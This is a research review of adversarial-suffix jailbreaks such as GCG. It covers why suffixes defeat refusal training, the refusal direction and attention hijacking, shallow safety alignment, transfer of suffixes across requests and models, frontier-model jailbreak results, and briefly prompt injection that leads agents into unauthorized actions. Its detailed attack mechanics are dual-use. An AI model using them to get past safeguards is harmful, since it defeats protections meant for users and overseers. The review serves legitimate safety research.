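A successful suffix is not enough to prove that safety training is shallow, though people often treat it as proof. Shallow here means that training has added only a thin layer of refusal to a model that is otherwise willing to help with anything. Search algorithms can also force text that has nothing to do with refusal, such as the random tokens in the *Claudini* experiments and the unlikely GPT-2 outputs in Carlini and colleagues' tests. GCG's results may therefore partly reflect how steerable models are in general. With enough searching, an attacker can find an input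 that pushes a model towards almost any short output.

Steerability alone does not easily explain why a model goes on to write a harmful answer when GCG has forced only an agreeable opening. In the random-token task, by contrast, the optimizer has to force every token of the target output. A model with more robust refusals might begin "Sure, here is" and then decline.

One suffix can also work on many requests it was not optimized for, so it must affect something that refusals of different requests have in common. This is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks, because ordinary instructions work across requests too. "Reply in Polish" changes the answer to almost any question, but that doesn't show that the model's habit of replying in English is defective.

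In Tulu 3, GCG needed nearly nine times as much computation to get harmful answers to half the requests after preference training as before any fine-tuning, so the training made those answers harder to obtain. But the pretrained model would already give such answers. The comparison therefore measures how much resistance the training added, but it doesn't show whether refusals are easier to override than other equally strong tendencies.

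A better control would train different habits into two copies of one model and attack both in the same way. Researchers could train one copy to refuse maths questions and the other to answer them only in French, until both habits were equally reliable. They would then use GCG to search for suffixes that made each copy answer in English, with the same questions, target openings and amount of computation. They would also need to check that the target openings were equally unlikely for both copies before the attack, since a less likely target is harder to reach.

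If suffix attacks took about as much effort to break refusal as to break another fine-tuned habit, that would be evidence that fine-tuned habits in general are easy to override. If refusal took much less effort to break, there would be good reason to think that something about refusal itself was weak. Developers who rely on refusals would have a problem in either case, but the remedy might differ. A general weakness would call for models that are harder to steer with strange text, while a weakness in refusal could be fixed by changing how models learn to refuse.

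### Whether attacked models keep their abilities

An attack may get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer. Judges often miss this because it is hard to check dangerous instructions for accuracy. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and maths. They then attacked the models and marked their answers. Every attack they tried on the models trained to refuse maths got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%, a loss they call the jailbreak tax.

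Newer models lose much less of their capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 attacks to Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it used its maximum amount of reasoning. These losses are relative, so a fall from 60% to 40% accuracy would count as a loss of one third.

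Most of the 28 attacks wrote the question in a cipher, and much of the drop in accuracy came from having to decode it. In a sample of responses from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with answer accuracy (0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A GCG suffix, which leaves the question in plain language, barely lowered accuracy on any model.

That result gives some support to the idea that a suffix can leave a model's understanding intact. It does not show that the suffix overcame any refusals, because the models answered the same benchmark questions without an attack. The 2025 study first made its models refuse every question, so it tested both steps together. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best score for each attack, which gives a lower tax than an average would.

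Attacks still reduced performance on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training working as an agent, the average loss was 40%. For questions that a model can answer largely from memory, developers can no longer rely on an attack to make the answer worse.

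### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Most published GCG experiments use models that are small or several years old. For leading commercial systems, the best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute, a government body, pays experts to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many harmful requests to one system. By the time of the report, they had found at least one in every system they tested.

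The time needed to break a system varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, an expert broke one system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks succeeded on 98% and 89% of requests, so attack success rates alone would have made the systems look about equally weak.

Progress in one area did not carry over to others. One model took five hours to break on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took about 20 minutes to break, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. Davies (2025), who works on the institute's attacks, calls time a rough measure in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. It also depends on the skill of the people involved.

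Greater capability alone has done little to make systems resistant to attack. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Higher-scoring models were slightly more resistant, but the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to companies' deliberate investment in additional training and in separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges.

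Those classifiers make the results hard to use as evidence about safety training, because an attack that takes seven hours has to defeat the whole system, and the model's own refusals may be no stronger than before. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automates this kind of attack and generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

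Later results show both continued weakness and improvement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak obtained prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used new training techniques to strengthen the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates are more direct evidence about safety training than the time needed to break a complete system. However, they cover only attacks that OpenAI chose to include, and Andriushchenko and colleagues' work on GPT-4o shows that attacks can succeed much more often once attackers adapt them to a particular model. According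 to Astra's system card, the gain extends to longer interactions, and OpenAI checked it with internal and external attackers.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak for Fable 5.1 that rates as critical on the company's draft severity scale, which does not rule out less severe ones. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although safety instructions from the developer improved its behaviour. That result came from standard safety tests with no suffix search, so even ordinary refusals do not improve with every new model.

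## What a successful suffix changes inside the model

A successful suffix leaves the wording of the harmful request unchanged, so it must change how the model processes the request. Researchers with white-box access have looked for that change in the model's representation of refusal, the first words of its answer, and how information moves from the prompt to the answer.

### Activations and the residual stream

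A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every layer then adds the outputs of two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the information already there:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

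The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's stream into probabilities for the next token. In a chat model, the last few tokens of the input come from a template that marks the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's reply. Any information that makes the model open with a refusal therefore has to reach the last template token.

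Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix that comes after the request cannot change any activation at the request's tokens. It can affect the output only through activations at its own positions and later ones, starting with the template.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models. At every layer and template position they computed

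r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They then picked the vector that best controlled refusal on separate examples without disturbing the model's other behaviour. This is the model's refusal direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an assistant keeps the endings of detective novels secret and answers other questions about them:

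| Request | Activation | Strength along r |
|---|---|---|
| How does novel A end? | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| How does novel B end? | (3, 9) | 9.0 |
| When did novel A come out? | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| When did novel B come out? | (0, 4) | 3.2 |

The two means are (4, 7) and (1, 3), so r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The last column is the dot product of each activation with r̂. For the first request, this is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.

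To remove the direction from an activation x, researchers subtract this component:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The first request moves from (5, 5) to (0.8, −0.6), where its strength is zero. Adding r to the question about novel A's publication date moves it from (2, 2) to (5, 6) and raises its strength to 7.8, which is in the range of the requests that the assistant refuses.

Arditi and colleagues tested both interventions. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction at every layer and token largely stopped them from refusing. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on two tests of knowledge and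 reasoning and one maths test changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent a concept such as harm or danger.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines how one adversarial suffix changes activations in the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. The paper compares 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. With the random string, activations at the last token stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. The result with the random string rules out the possibility that any added text would have had the same effect.

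### Whether one direction is enough

Even the original experiments give some reason for doubt. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat so that it could no longer represent the direction. The edited model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its default safety instructions, but to only 22.6% with them, so something other than the direction must have prevented most harmful answers when the instructions were present.

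Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting means. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that controlled refusal, as did any mixture of them with non-negative weights. They call the set of all such mixtures a cone.

Perpendicular directions can still be part of the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of a perpendicular pair, the other became weaker in the model's later layers. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions that affected refusal met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more produced more than removing the difference-of-means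 direction. However, all of the directions came from training on the same target responses, so the search may have missed mechanisms that different responses would reveal.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an incomplete question. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Most pairs of directions were only moderately similar, with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet adding any one of the directions made models refuse more of everything. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of refusal, such as whether the model gave moral objections or short statements of confusion.

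Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction computed from a single category eliminated at most 14.1% of refusals of harmful requests, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 81.1%. In Qwen-7B-Chat, removing one of the single-category directions eliminated 73.5%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core but also have features of their own.

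A method can learn to control refusal without an estimate of the refusal direction. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) trained rotations of a model's activations that controlled refusal even though they ended far from that direction. According to the paper, this does not prove that refusal has more than one dimension, because nobody has tested how much control a rotation would lose if it had to stay near that direction.

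A model that answers a request after a suffix attack may still have identified it as harmful, because identifying harm and refusing may be separate processes inside the model. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This is consistent with how attention works, since a suffix cannot erase what the model has already computed at the request's tokens. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

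### Why changing the opening changes the answer

GCG's loss covers only the opening of the response, so something else must explain why the model writes the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training takes a shortcut by mostly changing the probabilities of the first few output tokens, and that a model that has begun to refuse keeps refusing because such text usually continues that way.

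"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested whether the opening of a refusal is enough to reduce harmful responses from models that had received no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

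To find out whether real safety training uses the shortcut, they took harmful answers to the same 330 requests and fed them, token by token, to a safety-trained model and its base version. At each position they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

KL = Σ p_trained(token) × ln[p_trained(token) / p_base(token)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the base model starts with a refusing word 10% of the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time. If we treat all other words as one group, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

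Some invented probabilities show why this matters for a suffix. Split the chance of a forbidden answer into two parts:

p(answer) = p(opening) × p(rest | opening)

| Situation | p(opening) | p(rest given opening) | p(answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After shallow training | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Shallow training, with a suffix | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Deeper training, with a suffix | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

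Shallow training makes the answer very unlikely by lowering only the first factor, so an attack that restores that factor doesn't need to change the others.

Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses seldom include such refusals, and in reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training could penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also argues mathematically that later tokens contribute only small gradients when the rest of a response follows predictably from its beginning.

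Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests in which, half the time, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness, which fell only slightly. The KL divergence at later tokens rose, and attacks succeeded less often:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
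| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, requests from the same 330-item set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Reducing shallowness made suffixes less successful, which is good evidence that shallowness contributes to their success. But on the 330-item set, GCG still succeeded half as often as before, while supplying an opening almost stopped working. A suffix therefore probably does more than produce an opening. It stays in the input while the model writes, so it can also affect later tokens.

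Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the opening of an answer matters. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens of the answer close to their original probabilities, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

A model can still recognize harm even when safety training has weak control over later tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's reply into the middle of answers. The later these tokens were inserted, the more clearly their activations distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones.

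Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this does not necessarily make their safety training deeper. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that activations at the start of the reasoning strongly predict whether the model will refuse, and that later reasoning often has little influence. But training can change how deep the effect goes. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety with a method that kept the KL divergence high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general ones.

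### How suffixes dominate attention

An attention component consists of several heads. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the available tokens, with weights that add up to 1, so more weight on a suffix leaves less for the request. Suppose a head can pick up a refusal signal of 10 from the request and 0 from everything else. If a suffix reduces the head's weight on the request from 90% to 20%, the signal it writes into the residual stream falls from 9 to 2.

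Arditi and colleagues studied the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. Those heads normally attended mainly to the instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was present, their attention shifted to the suffix and they contributed much less to the refusal direction.

Ben-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied many more suffixes and asked why some work on far more requests than others. They traced GCG's effect to information flowing from the suffix to the template tokens just before the response, and they describe this flow as critical to the attack.

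They also measured how strongly this flow dominates the model's processing of the prompt. The dominance was unusually high for GCG suffixes and tended to be higher for suffixes that worked on more requests.

Favouring dominance during the search made suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases. Suppressing it inside the model at least halved attack success, with little loss of the model's usefulness. These results make it unlikely that dominance is just a side effect of a successful suffix.

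If a universal suffix controls what information reaches the template tokens, the request's subject has less influence on whether the model refuses, although the model must still use the request to answer it. The suffix may therefore need very little tailoring to any particular request.

The changes inside the model depend on where the adversarial text is placed. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) used GCG to find strings that go before the request. In successful attacks on a Llama model, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial string. Only the earlier layers gave more to the string. One plausible reason is that text before a request can alter the activations at the request's tokens, which a suffix cannot do. An attack that changes the request's representation depends less on drawing attention away from the request later.

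It is also unclear how much refusal depends on particular attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that models concentrate safety in a few heads and that spreading it more widely improves robustness. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that redirecting attention removed refusals, but switching off the 20 heads it ranked as most important for safety removed almost none. Giving a head misleading information may weaken refusal more than switching it off.

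### Suffixes that target the refusal direction

If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, a search that aims at it directly should also produce harmful answers. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They kept GCG's procedure for choosing tokens but replaced the loss. Instead of making an agreeable opening likely, the new loss penalizes any component along the refusal direction:

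L(suffix) = average of (x · r̂)²

In one version, the loss used a single layer and token position. In another, it averaged over every layer and position. Each search ran for 200 steps and produced one suffix, which they tested on new harmful requests:

| Condition | No refusal phrase in response | Harmful, according to Llama Guard | Harmful, according to HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
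| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The suffix aimed at all layers and positions removed nearly as many refusal phrases as deleting the direction did, but it produced hardly any harmful answers. The new loss does not reward useful responses. Deleting the direction leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so the model can still answer the request, whereas a suffix changes a great deal else.

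Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal is spread across the model, because targeting all layers worked better than targeting one. That ranking holds by the phrase count, but the single-position suffix did slightly better by the HarmBench classifier, and both figures are too low to support a conclusion about geometry. Cakar and colleagues also acknowledge that the broader loss may have worked better because it gave the optimizer more useful gradients.

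The tests on Gemma 3 are even weaker evidence about how refusal changes with scale. Attack success fell to zero on the 12-billion-parameter version, but that attack targeted an agreeable opening to the model's reply rather than the refusal direction, and the search used limited computation.

Wollschläger and colleagues had more success when they used GCG to search for suffixes that both made an agreeable opening likely and suppressed one of their independent refusal directions. The suffixes greatly reduced the direction's strength and produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction from the activations. Input text can therefore weaken at least one refusal direction other than the difference of means. Because the search also rewarded an agreeable opening, the result does not show how much of the effect came from suppressing the direction.

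Suffixes seem to reproduce some changes to a model's activations better than others. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for suffixes that would imitate the effect of adding a chosen direction to the activations. Suffixes meant to steer models away from refusal produced more harmful answers than no suffix on 22 harmful prompts, but their effect was much weaker than that of suffixes meant to make models write in German. This is some evidence against the idea that refusal is unusually easy to override, though the researchers did not match the two behaviours for strength beforehand.

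Besides weakening refusal, a suffix also strengthens other concepts inside the model. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared activations just before the response for prompts with and without GCG suffixes, using a dictionary of directions that stand for recognizable concepts. Across models, the suffixes increased the expression of concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, even though the actual requests were in plain language.

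### One process or several

The changes in attention, the refusal direction and the opening tokens could be steps in one process. The suffix dominates attention at the template tokens, so the attention heads there write less along the refusal direction. The response then no longer opens with a refusal, and it continues because safety training has done little to change the model's predictions for later tokens. Arditi and colleagues observed the first two changes together in Qwen 1.8B.

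The strongest evidence about suffixes comes from Ben-Tov and colleagues' changes to attention and Qi and colleagues' deeper training, because both altered a proposed cause and then measured how well suffix attacks worked. Removing or adding the refusal direction shows that it influences refusal, but those experiments involve no suffix. The other evidence is correlational. The refusal direction's strength falls when a suffix is present, but this was measured for one suffix on one model. Consistent with this, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that suffixes which push activations further from refusal transfer better. The KL measurements are also observational.

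A single causal chain does not explain all of these results. Adversarial text placed before the request succeeds without dominating attention in most layers, and Cakar and colleagues' suffixes removed refusal phrases without getting the model to answer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that the refusal direction stays active in the middle layers during attacks, which suppress some attention heads and leave others working. The refusal signal may survive in one part of the model but fail to reach the tokens that determine how the response begins.

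Researchers could test this by restoring the refusal direction at the template tokens to the strength it has without a successful suffix, while keeping the suffix's changes to attention. If the model refused again, the weakening of the refusal direction would explain most of the suffix's effect. If it still answered, the suffix would also have to be working in some other way.

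## How far suffixes transfer to other requests and other models

A suffix transfers when it works on a request or a model that the search did not use. Suppose GCG finds a suffix that makes one chatbot reveal the ending of a detective novel. If the suffix also makes that chatbot reveal the endings of other novels, it transfers across requests, and an attacker can search once and reuse the result. If it makes a different chatbot reveal the ending of the original novel, it transfers across models, and an attacker can search on an open model and then attack a closed one. If a test changes both the novel and the chatbot, a failure does not show which kind of transfer was missing.

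### The 2023 transfer experiment

The experiment that made transfer famous tested both kinds at once. Zou and colleagues used GCG to find three suffixes on the same 25 requests. Two came from searches on Vicuna in two sizes, and the third from a search that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They joined the three into a fourth, longer suffix and tried them all on 388 new requests to five commercial models:

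| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

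The last row describes an attacker who tries suffixes until one works. Each of the three short suffixes alone worked on fewer than half the requests to each model. The criterion for success was also easier to meet for PaLM-2, a Google model. PaLM-2 gave eight responses to each input, while the GPT and Claude models gave one, and a single harmful response counted as a success. With four suffixes, the attacker had up to 32 chances per request on PaLM-2. Elsewhere the paper reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, so quoted figures vary.

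GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target, because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Claude 2 resisted almost completely.

Zou and colleagues also found that searching longer could make a suffix transfer less well. During the first half of the four-model search, the loss on the source models fell and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the commercial models began to decline. This looks like overfitting, in which a solution fits the cases used to find it so closely that it does worse on others.

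### The challenge from open models

Meade and colleagues tested transfer across models on a larger scale. They used three sets of source models from the 2023 work, optimized three suffixes on each set and tried them on 13 open models. They kept the same requests they had used in the optimization, so a change of request could not explain a failure.

Transfer varied with the target model. Suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on the chatbot MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes from Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B. Suffixes barely transferred to models with preference training for safety. The average rise in harmful answers was zero for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma and one version of Starling.

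Meade and colleagues searched for suffixes on six preference-trained models individually and on three pairs, but none of these searches produced suffixes that worked consistently on other models. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

Suffixes failed to transfer between the two Llama 2 models in large part because the search had not found good ones in the first place, so the failure is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. Suffixes optimized on the larger model raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points, so they had little effect to carry over. When GCG optimized suffixes on both models together, two of the three produced no harmful answers from either.

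Meade and colleagues say their results do not contradict the 2023 paper. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, although they saw little on GPT-4. But they reject the belief that GCG suffixes transfer universally. For that claim to hold, they say, most runs of the search should produce a good suffix, and suffixes from one source should work on most other models. GCG met neither condition in their tests.

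The same study found that suffixes transferred much better across requests. On four models trained to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone, suffixes did better on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on requests for hate speech and requests about controversial topics, which are quite different from AdvBench. The effect was smaller on a fifth set of questions. All the test requests were of similar length, so longer ones might be harder to attack.

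### A few strong suffixes among many weak ones

Suffixes vary widely in how well they transfer, which averages don't show. Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests for each of four open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. Some requests were vulnerable to many of these suffixes. Some suffixes worked on many requests, and some even failed on the request they were optimized for but succeeded on others. Transfer between models was also uneven. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

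To find the strongest suffixes, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, optimized one suffix for each of 50 requests, using a single model each time, and then tried every suffix on all 50. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were broadly universal. On Llama 2, the best suffix worked on 88% of the requests, while suffixes tried only on the requests they were optimized for worked 34% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reported 92% for the best suffix.

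A suffix shared across requests also beat suffixes tailored to single requests in the 2023 tests on Llama 2, which suggests that many runs of GCG stop well short of the best solution. When Huang and colleagues repeated the search from ten random starting points, the resulting suffixes varied considerably in strength. Some requests produced strong suffixes significantly more often than others, so the variation was not due to chance alone.

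Picking the best of 50 suffixes by score tends to exaggerate how good it is, especially when the same requests are used to choose and score it. The exaggeration seems modest here, since the best Llama 2 suffix still worked on 80% of requests from a separate set. But that suffix was far from typical, as the suffixes Huang and colleagues tried on Llama 2 had an average success rate below 3%, while the five best averaged 61%.

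### How far this reconciles the two papers

Two teams can test the same algorithm on the same model and reach different conclusions about how well suffixes transfer. Suppose that 8% of suffixes each work on 80% of requests, and that the rest each work on 2%. A random suffix then has an expected success rate of about 8% (0.08 × 80% + 0.92 × 2%). A team that makes three suffixes has a 22% chance of finding at least one strong one (1 − 0.92³), while a team that makes 50 has a 98% chance. The first team will usually conclude that suffixes hardly work. If the second team reports its best result, it will conclude that a nearly universal suffix exists.

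Zou and colleagues reported the better of two suffixes and the combined success of four, whereas Meade and colleagues averaged three. But luck with rare suffixes is unlikely to explain all of Zou and colleagues' success, because they ran only three searches. Their searches also covered 25 requests and several models, which should favour suffixes that work widely, and GPT-3.5 was an easier target than Llama 2.

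Even the best suffixes transfer well to some models and poorly to others. Those that Huang and colleagues found on Llama 2 and Llama 3 worked on between 26% and 94% of requests to Vicuna and two Mistral models. But the best suffix from any other model worked on at most 4% of requests to Llama 2 and 2% of requests to Llama 3, so a suffix can work on nearly every request to its own model and almost none to another. Meade and colleagues' finding for Llama 2 held even when Huang and colleagues picked the best of 50 suffixes instead of averaging three.

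### Suffixes sampled without seeing the request

An attacker can also cover many requests with a large number of weak suffixes, provided that the suffixes succeed on different requests. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small generative model on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found on versions of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The generator learns the patterns in those suffixes and produces new ones at random. It does not receive the request as input, so it cannot tailor suffixes to the request. None of the training suffixes came from the models under attack.

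Rajput and Subramanyam sampled 100 suffixes for each of 100 AdvBench requests and counted the attack as successful on a request if any of its suffixes worked. By this measure, SALSA succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat and on every request to Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. It succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% to GPT-4o.

Most individual suffixes were weak. The middle column below gives the measured results on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and the last column gives the rate to expect if every suffix had an independent 5% chance of success:

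| Suffixes tried per request | Measured success | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rates stay fairly close to this simple model up to 25 suffixes and then fall below it, as they would if some requests were harder than others. Rajput and Subramanyam point out that a generator producing only a few highly reliable suffixes would have done much better with one attempt. The single-attempt rate is close to the 4-point gain that Meade and colleagues measured on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Attacks on that model can therefore almost always fail or almost always succeed, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets.

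Repeated attempts alone do not explain SALSA's success. An earlier generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, reads each request before it writes a suffix. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Adding training suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco raised its success rate to 22%, still about half of SALSA's.

SALSA did better when it didn't read the request, which suggests that successful suffixes exploit something common to many requests. On a second set of requests, which covered subjects such as financial fraud and psychological manipulation, it succeeded 85% or 97% of the time against Llama-2-13B-Chat, depending on the judge.

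The evidence for a structure shared across models is less clear. Rajput and Subramanyam credit the result on GPT-4o to training on suffixes from three model families, but about three quarters of those suffixes came from one model. The two generators also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

### Transfer to GPT-4 and later models

Ordinary GCG suffixes transfer much less well to GPT-4 and its successors than to GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues chose their best suffix from Llama 3 and tried it on 50 new requests. It worked on 20% of them with GPT-3.5, 2% with GPT-4o and none with GPT-4. When the search also suppressed the refusal direction, the rates rose to 86%, 22% and 30% respectively. Huang and colleagues also reached 76% on GPT-4o, but they used a different search method that starts from handwritten text, so that result is weak evidence about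 the meaningless strings that GCG finds.

More recent evidence comes from prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to get an AI agent to follow them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG and TAP to this problem in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. An attack succeeds if the agent takes an action the attacker wants, such as sending an unauthorized email, so the results are evidence about transfer in general more than about refusal training.

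Attacks optimized on several tasks at once also worked on new tasks, including tasks in different areas of work. But strings that GCG found on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

GPT-5 was still vulnerable to TAP, which refines its attack using the target's own responses. TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts. Given four independent attempts, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. A failed transfer attack is therefore poor evidence that a model would withstand an attack aimed directly at it.

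### Images that work on one model only

Attacks that use images show that one input can work on many requests without transferring to other models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 models that read both images and text. The optimized images always made the attacked model answer harmful requests, and a single image worked on many requests. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a language model or image-reading component with the attacked model.

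Optimizing adversarial images on more models did not help them transfer to others. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized images on sets of eight models, and each image worked on all eight but on no model outside its set. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. With text suffixes, however, Zou and colleagues had found that adding Guanaco to the search greatly improved transfer to Claude 1.

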